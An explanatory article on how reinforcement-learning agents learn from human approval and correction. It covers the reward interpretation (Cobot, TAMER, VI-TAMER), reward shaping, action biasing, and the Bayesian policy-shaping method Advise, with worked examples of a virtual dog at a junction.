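# Learning behaviour from human approval and correction: policy shaping and models of the trainer's feedback strategy

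## Teaching an agent with approval and correction

Learning from evaluative feedback is a branch of machine learning in which a person teaches an agent by judging its actions. The agent may be a robot, a game character or any other program that chooses actions. A trainer watches it act and may press one button for "right", press another for "wrong", or do nothing. The agent has to work out how the trainer wants it to behave from the sequence of presses and the times when the trainer does nothing. The methods come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, and some also draw on what psychologists and dog trainers know about praise and punishment.

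Most work in the field assumes that the trainer has a target policy in mind, a rule that gives the action to take in each situation. The agent cannot see this rule. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) define the agent's goal as learning the target policy that the trainer communicates through feedback. Pressing either button is explicit feedback, and silence means that the trainer saw an action and pressed neither.

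Some agents learn from environmental reward as well as from a trainer's feedback, while others have only the feedback. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) studies an agent that learns from both. In the experiments in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015), the agent learns only from the trainer's responses. Both groups allow for imperfect feedback. Griffith and colleagues assume that the trainer knows the right answer, but that noise corrupts some labels before they reach the agent and some actions get no label. Loftin and colleagues estimated an average error rate of about 8.5 percent in the explicit feedback of volunteers who taught a virtual dog.

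### Why train by feedback

People usually tell a reinforcement learner what to do by writing a reward function, a formula that scores its actions. For many tasks, nobody can write a good one. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) describe the typical failure, in which a designer writes a simple formula that roughly captures the intended behaviour and the agent scores well on it without doing what the designer wanted. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) still describes traditional reward design as manual trial and error that takes a lot of expert knowledge and scales poorly to long, complex tasks.

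A person can instead demonstrate the task for the agent to imitate, but only if the person can perform it. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) adds tasks that people do badly. Judging a task takes less skill than performing it, just as a listener can hear that a piano is out of tune without knowing how to tune it. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which an agent that learned from feedback outperformed its own trainers, so the trainer's skill at the task does not limit the agent's.

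Feedback also suits people who cannot program. MacGlashan and colleagues doubt that end users will ever specify a robot's behaviour in code. They cite animal training as proof that simple positive and negative signals can produce complex behaviour. People have trained animals this way to guide the blind and to find mines in the ocean.

Feedback is not always the best way to teach an agent, however. Loftin and colleagues mention an earlier comparison of feedback with demonstration in which the better method depended on the task. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) notes that a trainer in a complicated environment may be unable to judge one small piece of behaviour, and gives this as a reason to ask people for preferences between behaviours instead. Some reinforcement learners also need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and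 Christiano and colleagues consider it impractical to have a person score all of it directly.

A demonstration fairly plainly means "do this", but, as Loftin and colleagues point out, a trainer's "right" or "wrong" can be ambiguous at first.

### States, actions and values

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process. A state *s* describes the agent's situation, and an action *a* is one of the things the agent can do there. A transition function gives the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to each possible next state. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The environmental reward R(s, a) is the number the agent receives from its environment for taking *a* in *s*, such as the points for eating a pellet in Pac-Man. It is separate from anything the trainer does. A policy π gives the probability π(s, a) of taking each action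 in each state, and a deterministic policy always chooses the same action in a given state.

The running example is a virtual dog at a junction, where it can go left, ahead or right. The junction is the state, and the three directions are the actions. The trainer's verdicts are called "positive" and "negative" here so that "right" refers only to the direction. So far, the trainer has given "left" two positive labels, "ahead" one negative label, and "right" none. "Right" may have no labels because the dog has never gone that way, or because it did and the trainer stayed silent.

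An ordinary reinforcement learner takes into account rewards beyond the next step. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states its goal as choosing the policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. Most of the methods here multiply a reward *k* steps away by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a bone worth 10 points that is two steps past the junction counts for 8.1 points at the junction.

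Three quantities follow from this.

- The action value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted total if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy π from then on.
- The state value V(s) is the expected discounted total if the agent follows π from the start. It equals the average of the Q-values in that state, each weighted by the probability that π takes the action.
- The advantage is the difference between them, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). It measures how much better an action is than what the current policy would achieve on average from the same state.

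Suppose the Q-values at the junction are 8 for left, 2 for ahead and 5 for right, and that no route leads back to the junction, so the dog's habits there cannot change these values. If the dog picks a direction at random, with equal chances, V is 5 and the advantages are +3 for left, −3 for ahead and 0 for right. If the dog always goes left, V is 8 and the advantages are 0 for left, −6 for ahead and −3 for right. The advantages differ between the two cases because V differs, even though the Q-values are the same.

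### One choice or a chain of choices

In a full Markov decision process, the agent's action affects which state comes next. A contextual bandit is a simpler problem in which the agent sees a situation (the "context"), acts and receives a result, but its action has no effect on which context comes next. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, describe the difference as one of control, since a reinforcement learner tries to steer the sequence of states instead of taking it as given and doing its best at each point, as a bandit learner does.

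The main user studies of Loftin and colleagues used a contextual bandit. A dog stood in the middle of the screen, and every two seconds a rat approached from one of twelve points, three along each edge. The dog ran towards one of the four edges, and chased the rat away if it chose the edge the rat was coming from. Its choice did not affect where the next rat appeared. With twelve contexts and four actions there are 4^12 deterministic policies, almost 17 million, but the problem splits into twelve separate four-way choices. Foster and Rakhlin note that when a learner handles contexts one at a time like this, nothing it learns in one context helps it in another.

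Sequential tasks are harder to teach and learn. MacGlashan and colleagues had people train a dog to cross a grid to a goal as fast as possible while avoiding certain cells, and Griffith and colleagues used miniature versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. In such tasks a step may be good only because of where it leads, so the agent has to consider whether a label refers to the step itself or to its consequences. This question does not arise in a bandit, where every action has the same future and the best action is the one with the best immediate result.

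The junction is a bandit problem with a single context if the dog goes back to the same starting point after every choice, and a sequential problem if "left" leads to a second junction and "right" to a dead end.

### Bayes' rule and likelihood ratios

Methods that treat labels as evidence about the target policy need a way to add the evidence up, and they use Bayes' rule. The convenient form here works with odds, meaning the ratio of one hypothesis's probability to another's. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observation if that hypothesis is true, and the likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses on this score. The rule is then a multiplication:

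posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), the odds of one hypothesis over another shift by how much better the first predicts the data.

The rule extends to more than two hypotheses. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* gives a murder case with three suspects, Green, White and Mustard, whose odds of guilt start at 20 : 2 : 1. The weapon turns out to be a wrench, which Green would have used with probability 60 percent, White with 90 percent and Mustard with 30 percent, a ratio of 2 : 3 : 1. Multiplying term by term gives 40 : 6 : 1. The wrench raises White's odds relative to Green's, but Green is still the chief suspect because White started so far behind. Only the ratio of the likelihoods matters, because doubling or halving all three would leave the final odds the same.

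At the junction, the three hypotheses are that the trainer wants left, ahead or right. With no initial reason to favour any of them, the odds start at 1 : 1 : 1. Suppose that when this trainer presses a button, the label agrees with the target policy four times in five. A positive label after "left" then has probability 0.8 if the trainer wants left and 0.2 if the trainer wants ahead or right, a ratio of 4 : 1 : 1. The second positive label multiplies the odds by the same ratio, giving 16 : 1 : 1, or a probability of about 89 percent for "left". "Ahead" and "right" are still equally likely after these two labels. The negative label on "ahead" updates the odds in the same way and makes "ahead" less likely than "right".

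That calculation rests on two assumptions. The first is that the trainer's errors are independent given the target policy, which is what allows the ratios to be multiplied. If the trainer misjudges the same corner in the same way each time, two labels provide less evidence than the product of their ratios. The second is the figure of 0.8, which is a guess about how often the trainer is right. The conclusion is sensitive to this guess. Each press from a trainer who is right 95 percent of the time contributes a ratio of 19 to 1, while a press from one who presses at random contributes 1 to 1, which changes nothing. Silence can be treated in the same way. It is evidence only if the trainer is more likely to stay silent after a correct action than after an incorrect one, or the reverse.

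### Four readings of a trainer's signal

Before an agent can use the dog's record at the junction, its designer must decide what a label represents. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews three interpretations, and Loftin and colleagues offer another.

- A signal is a reward, a quantity that the agent should try to maximise, as in the chat-room agent Cobot and in TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement).
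- A signal is a label on the right action, a fallible statement that the action just taken is or is not the one the trainer wants, as in Advise, the algorithm with which Griffith and colleagues introduced policy shaping.
- A signal is a message whose meaning depends on the trainer's habits of praising, correcting and staying silent, as in the Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL) of Loftin and colleagues.
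- A signal is a comparison with the learner's current behaviour, positive when an action improves on it and negative when it falls short, as in COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which MacGlashan and colleagues developed.

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, write three of these as formulas for the feedback *f* that follows action *a* in state *s*. Reward feedback is f = R(s, a). Policy feedback, their name for a label on the right action, is f = 1 if the target policy would take *a* and f = 0 otherwise. Advantage feedback is f = A(s, a), computed from the agent's current policy. If a dog already goes left at every visit, and the trainer wants it to, going left again earns 1 under policy feedback and 0 under advantage feedback.

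## Feedback as reward

According to Griffith and colleagues, the most common way to use human feedback in reinforcement learning is to turn it into reward, with +1 for positive feedback and −1 for negative feedback.

Treating feedback as a numerical reward lets a designer use many existing reinforcement learning algorithms unchanged. Numbers also preserve degrees of approval, since a trainer can press a key three times for an excellent move and once for a passable one. A program can also fit a function to the numbers to predict the trainer's verdict in states the trainer never judged.

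Reward can also describe a goal, whereas labels on individual actions teach only the trainer's own route to it. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, give the example of a reward of 0 for a step that reaches the goal and −1 for every other step. An agent that maximises the total reward will look for the shortest route, which may be better than any the trainer knows, and for another if that one is blocked.

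### Cobot

Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000), in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, tried using feedback as reward with many trainers at once. Their agent, Cobot, was a program that took part in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where people chat in virtual rooms. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions: staying quiet, introducing two users, commenting on the mood of the room, starting one of two versions of a local word game called a "roll call", or raising a topic in one of four ways.

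Any user could train Cobot by typing "reward" or "punish". A hug counted as a weaker reward and a spank as a weaker punishment. Cobot attributed each signal to its latest action, and the learning algorithm passed some of the credit or blame back to earlier actions in the standard way. Cobot learned separate values for each user and mixed the policies it had learned for the users in the room, so that a few enthusiastic trainers could not dominate its behaviour.

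Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every twenty actions. Most users gave so little feedback that the policy Cobot learned for them stayed close to random. One user, "User M", gave 594 of the rewards and punishments and clearly liked roll calls. Cobot learned to choose roll calls with probability 0.99 for this user, and its behaviour shifted towards them when User M was present.

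Yet Cobot's average reward went down over the five months, which would normally mean that learning had failed. Isbell and colleagues attribute the decline to users' tastes changing as the novelty wore off and to satisfied users no longer giving feedback. User M and another dedicated trainer both gave less feedback as Cobot came to match their preferences. This complicates treating feedback as reward, because an agent that maximises reward has a reason to abandon a behaviour once the praise for it stops, and here it stopped partly because the behaviour was right.

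### TAMER

TAMER also turns feedback into numbers, but it does not add them up over time. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), the TAMER agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the trainer's signal for action *a* in state *s*.

1. It adds up the trainer's signals since the last step and calls the total *h*.
2. If *h* is not zero, it compares *h* with its prediction for the action it has just taken, and adjusts the model to reduce the error. If *h* is zero, it skips the update, because the trainer may have looked away or finished training.
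3. It observes the new state and takes the action with the highest Ĥ(s, a).

In Knox and Stone's experiments the model is linear. A list of features **f** describes the state and action, a list of weights **w** says how much each feature counts, and the prediction is Ĥ(s, a) = **w** · **f**. The update, with a step size α, is

**w** ← **w** + α (h − **w** · **f**) **f**

Suppose that at the junction each direction has its own feature, every prediction starts at 0 and α is 0.2. The first positive label raises the prediction for "left" to 0.2, and the second raises it to 0.36. The negative label lowers "ahead" to −0.2, while "right" stays at 0, so the dog goes left. If the trainer now decides that "right" is correct, two negative labels on "left" lower its prediction to about −0.13, which is below the 0 for "right", so the dog tries "right".

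Most reinforcement learners take some random actions to discover what works. Knox and Stone found that TAMER often did not need to, because a trainer's disapproval eventually leads the agent to try something else. The agent still needs another way to explore if the trainer does not know that a good action exists.

Feedback also arrives late, because people need time to react. In a game with several steps a second, the agent has already moved on by the time the trainer presses a key. TAMER assumes that each signal is about one recent action and divides the credit according to how likely each action is to be the target. If *p*(x) is the probability density of a delay of *x* seconds, an action that began *t* seconds before the signal and ended *u* seconds before it receives

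credit = ∫ p(x) dx, from x = u to x = t

The credits add up to 1. The agent uses them as weights to sum the features of its recent actions, then makes a single update with that sum in place of **f**.

Knox and Stone used this method for Mountain Car, a standard test problem where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The car acted about every 0.15 seconds, and they assumed the trainer's delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. If the trainer presses a key just as a step ends, the action in that step gets no credit, because the trainer is assumed to need at least 0.2 seconds to react. The action before it gets 25 percent, and the two before that get 37.5 percent each.

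TAMER's results support human feedback as a way to learn fast, but not as a way to reach the best final performance. Nine people trained it to play Tetris, and after two practice runs their agents cleared an average of about 66 lines a game by the third game. The strongest automatic methods of the time cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. In Mountain Car, agents trained by 19 people beat a conventional learner for the first five attempts, after which a version of that learner tuned for 20 attempts caught up. The four trainers with no computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

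### Looking ahead

TAMER already departs from pure reward maximisation, because it considers only the next signal, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. Knox and Stone argue that the trainer thinks about the long-term effects of an action before judging it. A trainer who approves of "left" has considered what lies beyond the junction, so the agent doesn't need to add up the approval it expects later.

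Knox and Stone, who developed TAMER, call the trainer's signal "a direct label on recent state-action pairs" and say that it is not an exact replacement for environmental reward. This is close to the view that feedback is a label on the right action. TAMER uses its predictions of the trainer's feedback only to rank the actions in each state, so two models that rank them the same way produce the same behaviour.

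The disadvantage is that the trainer has to judge behaviour step by step and cannot simply reward reaching the goal. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) describe learners that seek long-term reward as easier for the trainer when they work, but harder to design.

In their 2014 paper, Knox and Stone noticed that earlier systems had all discounted future human reward unusually heavily. Cobot's discount factor was 0.7, while systems with a programmed reward rarely go below 0.9. To find out why, they built VI-TAMER, which learns Ĥ as TAMER does but then treats it as a reward and plans ahead. It repeatedly updates the value of every state by

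V(s) ← max over a of [Ĥ(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)]

where T is the transition function and the sum runs over all possible next states *s′*. The agent must therefore know how its actions change the world. With γ = 0 the future term disappears and VI-TAMER chooses actions as TAMER does.

Online workers used VI-TAMER to teach a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 cells. In one version, each attempt ended when the robot reached the water. The robot succeeded less often with a higher discount factor, which gives more weight to future reward. A proposed explanation is that people give so much praise that the robot can collect more reward by going round in circles than by finishing. The groups had only 7 to 10 trainers each, but the difference in success rate between discount factors of 0 and 1 was very unlikely to be due to chance.

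In another version, the robot returned to the start when it found the water, and the task continued. Reaching the goal no longer ended the reward, and agents with a discount factor of 0.99 now did as well as short-sighted ones. They had also learned something about the goal itself. Of the 19 agents successfully trained at 0.99, 18 could reach the water from all ten test cells off the usual path. When the researchers blocked that path, 9 of the 19 found another route, while no agent with a discount factor below 0.9 did.

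That success depended on the small maze, where the computer could update every state many times between steps. In a large task, an agent has to concentrate its planning on states near its current position. When Knox and Stone tested a planner of this kind in the same maze, the median agent took 250 steps to first find the water, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER. They recommend short-sighted learning for current applications and long-term learning as a research goal. So they obtained the advantage of describing a goal through reward only in a small task with no end point and nearly perfect planning.

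### Reward shaping

If the environment already supplies a reward, a designer can add the trainer's feedback to it. This is reward shaping:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + human reward for (s, a)

The extra reward can change which policy is best. In an example from Brown University (2024), an agent should ride a bicycle to a distant goal and receives a bonus for keeping its balance. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, the agent may do better by riding in circles and collecting the bonus.

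Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found which extra rewards are safe. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be an estimate of how close the state is to the goal. The extra reward for moving from *s* to *s′* is then the discounted change in potential:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is safe because the total extra reward over a run depends only on the starting state, s₀. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second, discounted by γ, contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the Φ(s₁) terms cancel. The same happens at every later step, until only −Φ(s₀) is left. (If the task ends, the final state must have a potential of 0.) Every policy's total changes by this same amount, so the best policy is still the best.

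The condition is also necessary in general, because any extra reward without this form makes a wrong policy optimal in at least one environment. Other additions may be harmless in a particular environment, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) gives the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies.

Wiewiora (2011) proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial Q-values have the potential function Φ added to them. Such shaping therefore gives the learner a starting estimate that its own experience can later correct.

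Human feedback need not be potential-based. Without discounting, potential-based rewards must add up to zero around any loop. Suppose the dog goes left from the junction and then walks back. A trainer who gives +1 for going left and stays silent on the return has rewarded the loop with +1. To meet the condition, the trainer would have to give a total of −1 on the return. Griffith and colleagues make the related point that infrequent or sometimes incorrect feedback can violate the condition.

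Even if trainers did give potential-based feedback, it would not help every agent. When feedback is the only reward, potential-based feedback gives every policy the same total reward from a given starting state, so an agent that only maximises reward learns nothing about what to do.

A program can convert feedback into a potential after receiving it. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) tested a method that sets Φ(s) to the highest Ĥ(s, a) of any action available in state s and rewards the agent for changes in Φ. This keeps information about which states are good but discards the trainer's judgement of individual actions.

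### Action biasing and control sharing

That method was one of eight that Knox and Stone tried for combining the two kinds of reward. They regard human feedback as rich in information but flawed, and environmental reward as poor in information but correct by definition, so feedback should guide the agent early on and then fade. According to Griffith and colleagues, action biasing and control sharing consistently did best of the eight. Both convert feedback to numbers but use them only to choose actions, leaving the environmental reward unchanged.

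In Griffith and colleagues' version, a positive label is worth r_h and a negative label −r_h. A table H[s, a] stores the feedback for each action in each state, and B[s, a] controls how much that feedback influences the agent. The agent learns its own estimate of the action's value, Q̂(s, a), from the environment.

Action biasing adds the feedback to this estimate when the agent chooses:

a = argmax over a of [Q̂(s, a) + B[s, a] × H[s, a]]

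Here "argmax" means the action that gives the highest total. Control sharing switches between the trainer's favourite action and the agent's usual method of choosing:

P(a = argmax over a of H[s, a]) = min(B[s, a], 1)

Suppose the dog also receives environmental reward, and early in training it estimates the value of "left" as 3 and "right" as 5. The trainer then gives "left" one positive label, and B for that action becomes 1. Under action biasing with r_h = 10, "left" scores 13 and the dog goes left. With r_h = 1, "left" scores 4 and the dog goes right. Under control sharing, the dog goes left for both values of r_h, because only the ranking in H matters.

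The designer has to set three parameters by hand:

- **The size of the human reward, r_h.** Griffith and colleagues used 100 for action biasing. Control sharing gives the same results whatever its value.
- **The increase in influence, b.** Each label on an action in a state raises B[s, a] by this amount, which they set to 1.
- **The decay, d.** At every other time step B[s, a] falls by this amount, which they set to 0.001. In the example, B would drop from 1 to 0.5 after 500 steps without another label on "left", and control sharing would then follow the trainer half the time.

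Their version of reward shaping uses the same three parameters and adds B[s, a] × H[s, a] to the environmental reward itself. In Frogger, they had to reduce r_h to 1 for this method because larger values could trap the agent in endless loops.

None of these settings can be worked out directly from how reliable the trainer is. Griffith and colleagues found that a large r_h works well when feedback is consistent and a small one when it is inconsistent, while the best values of b and d also depend on how long the agent needs to learn the task. Advise, which they compared with all three methods, replaces these settings with a single estimate of how often the trainer's labels are correct.

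## Feedback as a label on the right action

When a trainer tells an agent "that was wrong", Advise treats this as evidence about which action is correct in that state, without converting it into a reward of −1. Bahrpeyma therefore classes Advise as guidance that acts on the policy without changing the reward, whereas TAMER replaces the reward with predicted human feedback.

Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, defend treating feedback as a label by comparing what each interpretation requires of the trainer. If feedback is a label, the trainer only has to approve of good actions and disapprove of bad ones. If it is a reward to maximise, the trainer has to estimate all future reward, so that the penalty for causing a problem exceeds the reward the agent can then get for limiting the damage. If only the final state matters, the trainer must also give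 the same total reward along every path to it. If the actions themselves are the goal, as in a dance, the label interpretation is correct almost by definition.

Thomaz and Breazeal had already moved toward treating feedback as a label on the action by having negative feedback "undo" it, returning the agent to its previous state. Griffith and colleagues note that Thomaz and Breazeal's system still treats feedback as a reward or a value, as action biasing and control sharing do.

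### The model of the trainer

Two numbers describe the trainer in Advise.

- **L, the likelihood of feedback,** is the probability that the trainer labels an action at all.
- **C, the consistency,** is the probability that a label agrees with the target policy.

Both lie strictly between 0 and 1. C measures how accurate the labels are when they reach the agent, not how confident the trainer feels about them. Each label refers to the action just taken, and Griffith and colleagues leave delayed feedback to later work.

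The agent does not use L in its calculations, because the trainer is assumed to label a fixed share of actions regardless of their quality, so a missing label gives no information about whether an action was right. A low L slows learning only because labels arrive less often.

Because C is below 1, the agent has to weigh the labels against each other instead of ruling out every action that the trainer calls wrong. With C = 0.8, one label in five on a correct action is negative, so an agent that ruled out an action after a single negative label would soon rule out correct actions too.

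The model also uses the same C for correct and incorrect actions. *Policy Shaping from Simulated Critique in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies* (Sahni, Harrison and colleagues, 2016) uses separate rates. Praise follows 70 percent of correct actions and 20 percent of incorrect ones, while criticism follows 30 percent of correct actions and 60 percent of incorrect ones. Praise therefore multiplies the odds that an action is correct by 3.5, and criticism halves them.

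### From labels to a probability

Take one action in one state, and suppose that the trainer has given it *u* positive and *v* negative labels. If the action is correct, each positive label had probability C and each negative label 1 − C. If it is incorrect, the two probabilities change places. The probability of the whole record is therefore

P(record | correct) = K · C^u · (1 − C)^v

P(record | incorrect) = K · C^v · (1 − C)^u

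where K is the number of orders in which the labels could have come. Suppose the action is as likely as not to be correct before any labels arrive. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is correct is then the first line divided by the sum of both. K cancels, and so does a factor of C^v · (1 − C)^v. This leaves only the difference between the two counts, Δ = u − v:

P(correct | record) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

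At the junction, "left" has two positive labels (Δ = 2), "ahead" has one negative label (Δ = −1) and "right" has none (Δ = 0). With C = 0.8, the formula gives probabilities of 0.94, 0.20 and 0.50. They add up to more than 1 because the formula applies to each direction separately, and any number of directions can be correct.

Ten positive and eight negative labels have the same effect as two positive labels and no negative ones, because the formula treats C as known. A person who saw so many conflicting labels would start to doubt the trainer, but the formula keeps C at the value the designer set.

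### One correct action per state

For their experiments, Griffith and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the trainer has exactly one correct action in mind in each state. Praise for "left" is then also evidence against "ahead" and "right", so the agent has to consider the labels on all the actions together.

The hypotheses are now "left is the correct action", "ahead is the correct action" and "right is the correct action". If action *a* is correct, every other action *b* is incorrect, and the probability of all the labels in the state is proportional to

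C^u(a) · (1 − C)^v(a) × ∏ C^v(b) · (1 − C)^u(b), over all b ≠ a

This assumes that, once the correct action is given, the labels on one action do not depend on the labels on another. Every action contributes a factor of [C(1 − C)]^v, whichever hypothesis is true, so these factors cancel when the agent compares hypotheses. The remainder is the formula that Griffith and colleagues use for the feedback policy π_F, the policy that the labels alone would support:

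π_F(s, a) ∝ C^Δ(s,a) · (1 − C)^(sum of Δ(s,b) over all b ≠ a)

At the junction, this gives relative weights of 3.2 for "left", 0.05 for "ahead" and 0.2 for "right". The agent divides each weight by their sum to get probabilities.

The formula can be simpler. Dividing every weight by (1 − C) raised to the sum of *all* the Δ values in the state leaves the ratios unchanged, and gives

π_F(s, a) ∝ (C / (1 − C))^Δ(s,a)

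Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write Advise in an equivalent form, where each positive label multiplies an action's weight by C / (1 − C) and each negative label divides it by that factor. With C = 0.8 the factor is 4, so the weights are 4² = 16 for "left", 4⁻¹ = 0.25 for "ahead" and 4⁰ = 1 for "right". Dividing each weight by their sum, 17.25, gives probabilities of about 0.93, 0.01 and 0.06.

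We can extend the Bayes' rule calculation for the junction to a third label, a negative one on "ahead". The two positive labels on "left" gave odds of 16 : 1 : 1 for left, ahead and right. The negative label has probability 0.8 if the trainer wants left or right and 0.2 if the trainer wants ahead, a ratio of 4 : 1 : 4. Multiplying the two ratios gives 64 : 1 : 4, or 16 : 0.25 : 1.

"Right" falls from 0.50 under the first formula to 0.06 under this one, although nobody has labelled it. The agent therefore learns more from a single label, provided that only one action is correct.

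The factor C / (1 − C) also shows how much a trainer's reliability matters. Suppose the trainer labels only "left", which is correct, and the agent must reach 99 percent certainty. With C = 0.8, the agent needs four more positive labels than negative ones, which typically takes about seven labels. With C = 0.55, the factor is only 1.22 and the agent needs 27 more positive labels than negative ones. This takes about 270 labels, because positive labels outnumber negative ones by only 10 in every 100 on average. If C is below 0.5, the factor is less than 1, so praise counts against an action, as it should when the trainer is wrong more often than right.

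Griffith and colleagues conclude that the agent will eventually identify the correct action with certainty from the labels, as long as L is above 0 and C is not 0.5. This holds only if the trainer's errors are independent, an assumption that Cederborg and colleagues call an approximation. If the trainer keeps misjudging the same action, more labels make the agent more certain of the wrong judgement.

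The same formula can combine labels from several trainers, since each trainer contributes a factor based on that trainer's consistency. Erskine and colleagues simulate four trainers, with consistencies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. An agent given these values would multiply an action's weight by 9, 4, 1.5 and 0.43 respectively for a positive label. Their method instead estimates the values from the labels as it runs.

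### Adding the agent's own experience

Advise works alongside a reinforcement learner that receives environmental reward. Combining the two requires the learner's own estimate of how likely each action is to be the best.

Standard Q-learning does not supply this. It stores one number for each action in each state. When action *a* in state *s* earns a reward *r* and leads to state *s′*, it makes the update

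Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

where α is a step size between 0 and 1. The result is an estimate of the action's value with no record of how reliable the estimate is. A value of 5 may rest on one visit or on a thousand.

*Bayesian Q-learning* (Dearden, Friedman and Russell, 1998) replaces the single estimate of each Q-value with a probability distribution over its possible values. The method assumes that the total discounted reward after an action follows a normal distribution whose mean is the Q-value. The agent knows neither the mean nor the variance of this distribution. For each action in each state, it summarises its beliefs about both in four numbers, which it updates after every step.

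The agent turns these beliefs into a policy by sampling. Many times over, it draws a random value from its belief about each action and notes which action has the highest value. The share of draws in which "left" is highest is the estimated probability that "left" is best. Griffith and colleagues use these shares as the agent's own policy, π_R.

Suppose an agent estimates the values of two actions at 5 and 4. If its belief about each value is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the first action is best with probability 0.76. If more experience narrows both standard deviations to 0.25 and leaves the estimates unchanged, the probability rises to 0.998. An inexperienced agent's policy is therefore close to even, and it favours one action more strongly as evidence comes in.

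Advise multiplies the two policies and rescales the result so that it adds up to 1:

π(s, a) ∝ π_R(s, a) × π_F(s, a)

Suppose the dog's own experience gives probabilities of 0.2 for "left", 0.5 for "ahead" and 0.3 for "right". Multiplying by the label weights of 16, 0.25 and 1 gives 3.2, 0.125 and 0.3, which rescale to about 0.88, 0.03 and 0.08. After three labels from the trainer, the dog, which had favoured "ahead", goes left most of the time.

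The agent's own experience can still outweigh the trainer's feedback later. If the labels were mistakes and further experience changes the dog's own probabilities to 0.001, 0.998 and 0.001, the same weights give "ahead" a final probability of 0.94. Action biasing and control sharing need a decay parameter to make the trainer's influence fade. In Advise, the labels keep their full weight, but their influence shrinks as the agent's own estimates become more certain.

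### What the multiplication assumes

The product can be understood as another use of Bayes' rule, with the agent's own policy as the prior and the labels as new evidence. Erskine and colleagues build their extension of Advise this way.

Griffith and colleagues take the rule from Bailer-Jones and Smith (2011), in *Combining probabilities*, a technical note written for astronomers who want to classify objects from more than one kind of data. One model might estimate from an object's spectrum whether it is a star or a quasar, and another might estimate this from its brightness. If A and B are the two sets of data and *k* is a possible class, the combined probability is

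P(k | A, B) ∝ P(k | A) × P(k | B) / P(k)

Here P(k) is the prior that both models share, and dividing by it avoids counting it twice. Advise leaves out the division, which makes no difference if every action starts out equally likely to be correct, since P(k) is then the same for all of them.

The rule also requires the two sources to be independent once the true class is known. Bailer-Jones and Smith illustrate this with two students who take different exams on a Monday morning after a late rugby match. If one student does badly, a match is more likely, and so is a poor result for the other student. Someone who already knows about the match learns nothing about one result from the other.

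The corresponding condition for Advise is that, once the correct action is known, the trainer's labels give no further information about the rewards the agent has received. A trainer who watches the score can violate this condition. For example, Pac-Man might make a good move but die because a ghost happens to turn the same way. The agent loses 500 points, and the trainer labels the move wrong because of the death. Advise then treats the lost points and the label as independent evidence against the move, although both came from the same bad luck.

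The trainer's idea of a correct action must also match what the environment rewards. Griffith and colleagues define C as agreement with the policy that earns the most environmental reward. If a trainer wants the dog to take a scenic route but the environment rewards the shortest one, feedback and reward are evidence about different things, and their product estimates neither the trainer's preferred route nor the shortest one.

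The agent's own probabilities can also be wrong. Dearden and colleagues store a separate belief for each action in each state. They concede that the independence this implies is "likely to be violated", since the value of one state depends on the values of those that follow it. They also found that the simpler of their two update rules becomes confident too quickly and can settle on a poor strategy. This would weaken Advise, because a few correct labels cannot make an action likely once the agent has given it a probability near zero.

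Griffith and colleagues found that Bayesian Q-learning explored too little, so they added an exploration parameter and tuned it by hand for each game. Advise itself has only one parameter, C, but the learner it works with has several more.

### Tests on Pac-Man and Frogger

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise against action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping, with Bayesian Q-learning underneath all four. They used two small games.

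- **Pac-Man** had a grid of 5 × 5 cells with two food pellets and one ghost. The agent earned 500 points for winning and 10 for each pellet, and lost 500 for being caught and 1 for each time step.
- **Frogger** had a grid of 4 × 4 cells with two cars and two water hazards. The agent earned 500 points for crossing the road, and lost 500 for being run over or landing in the water and 1 for each time step.

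The trainer in these tests was a program, which let the researchers set L and C exactly. One researcher had labelled the best action in every state by hand. Where several actions were equally good, the researchers took 10 points from all but one, so that only one was correct. Cederborg and colleagues later repeated the Pac-Man test with human trainers.

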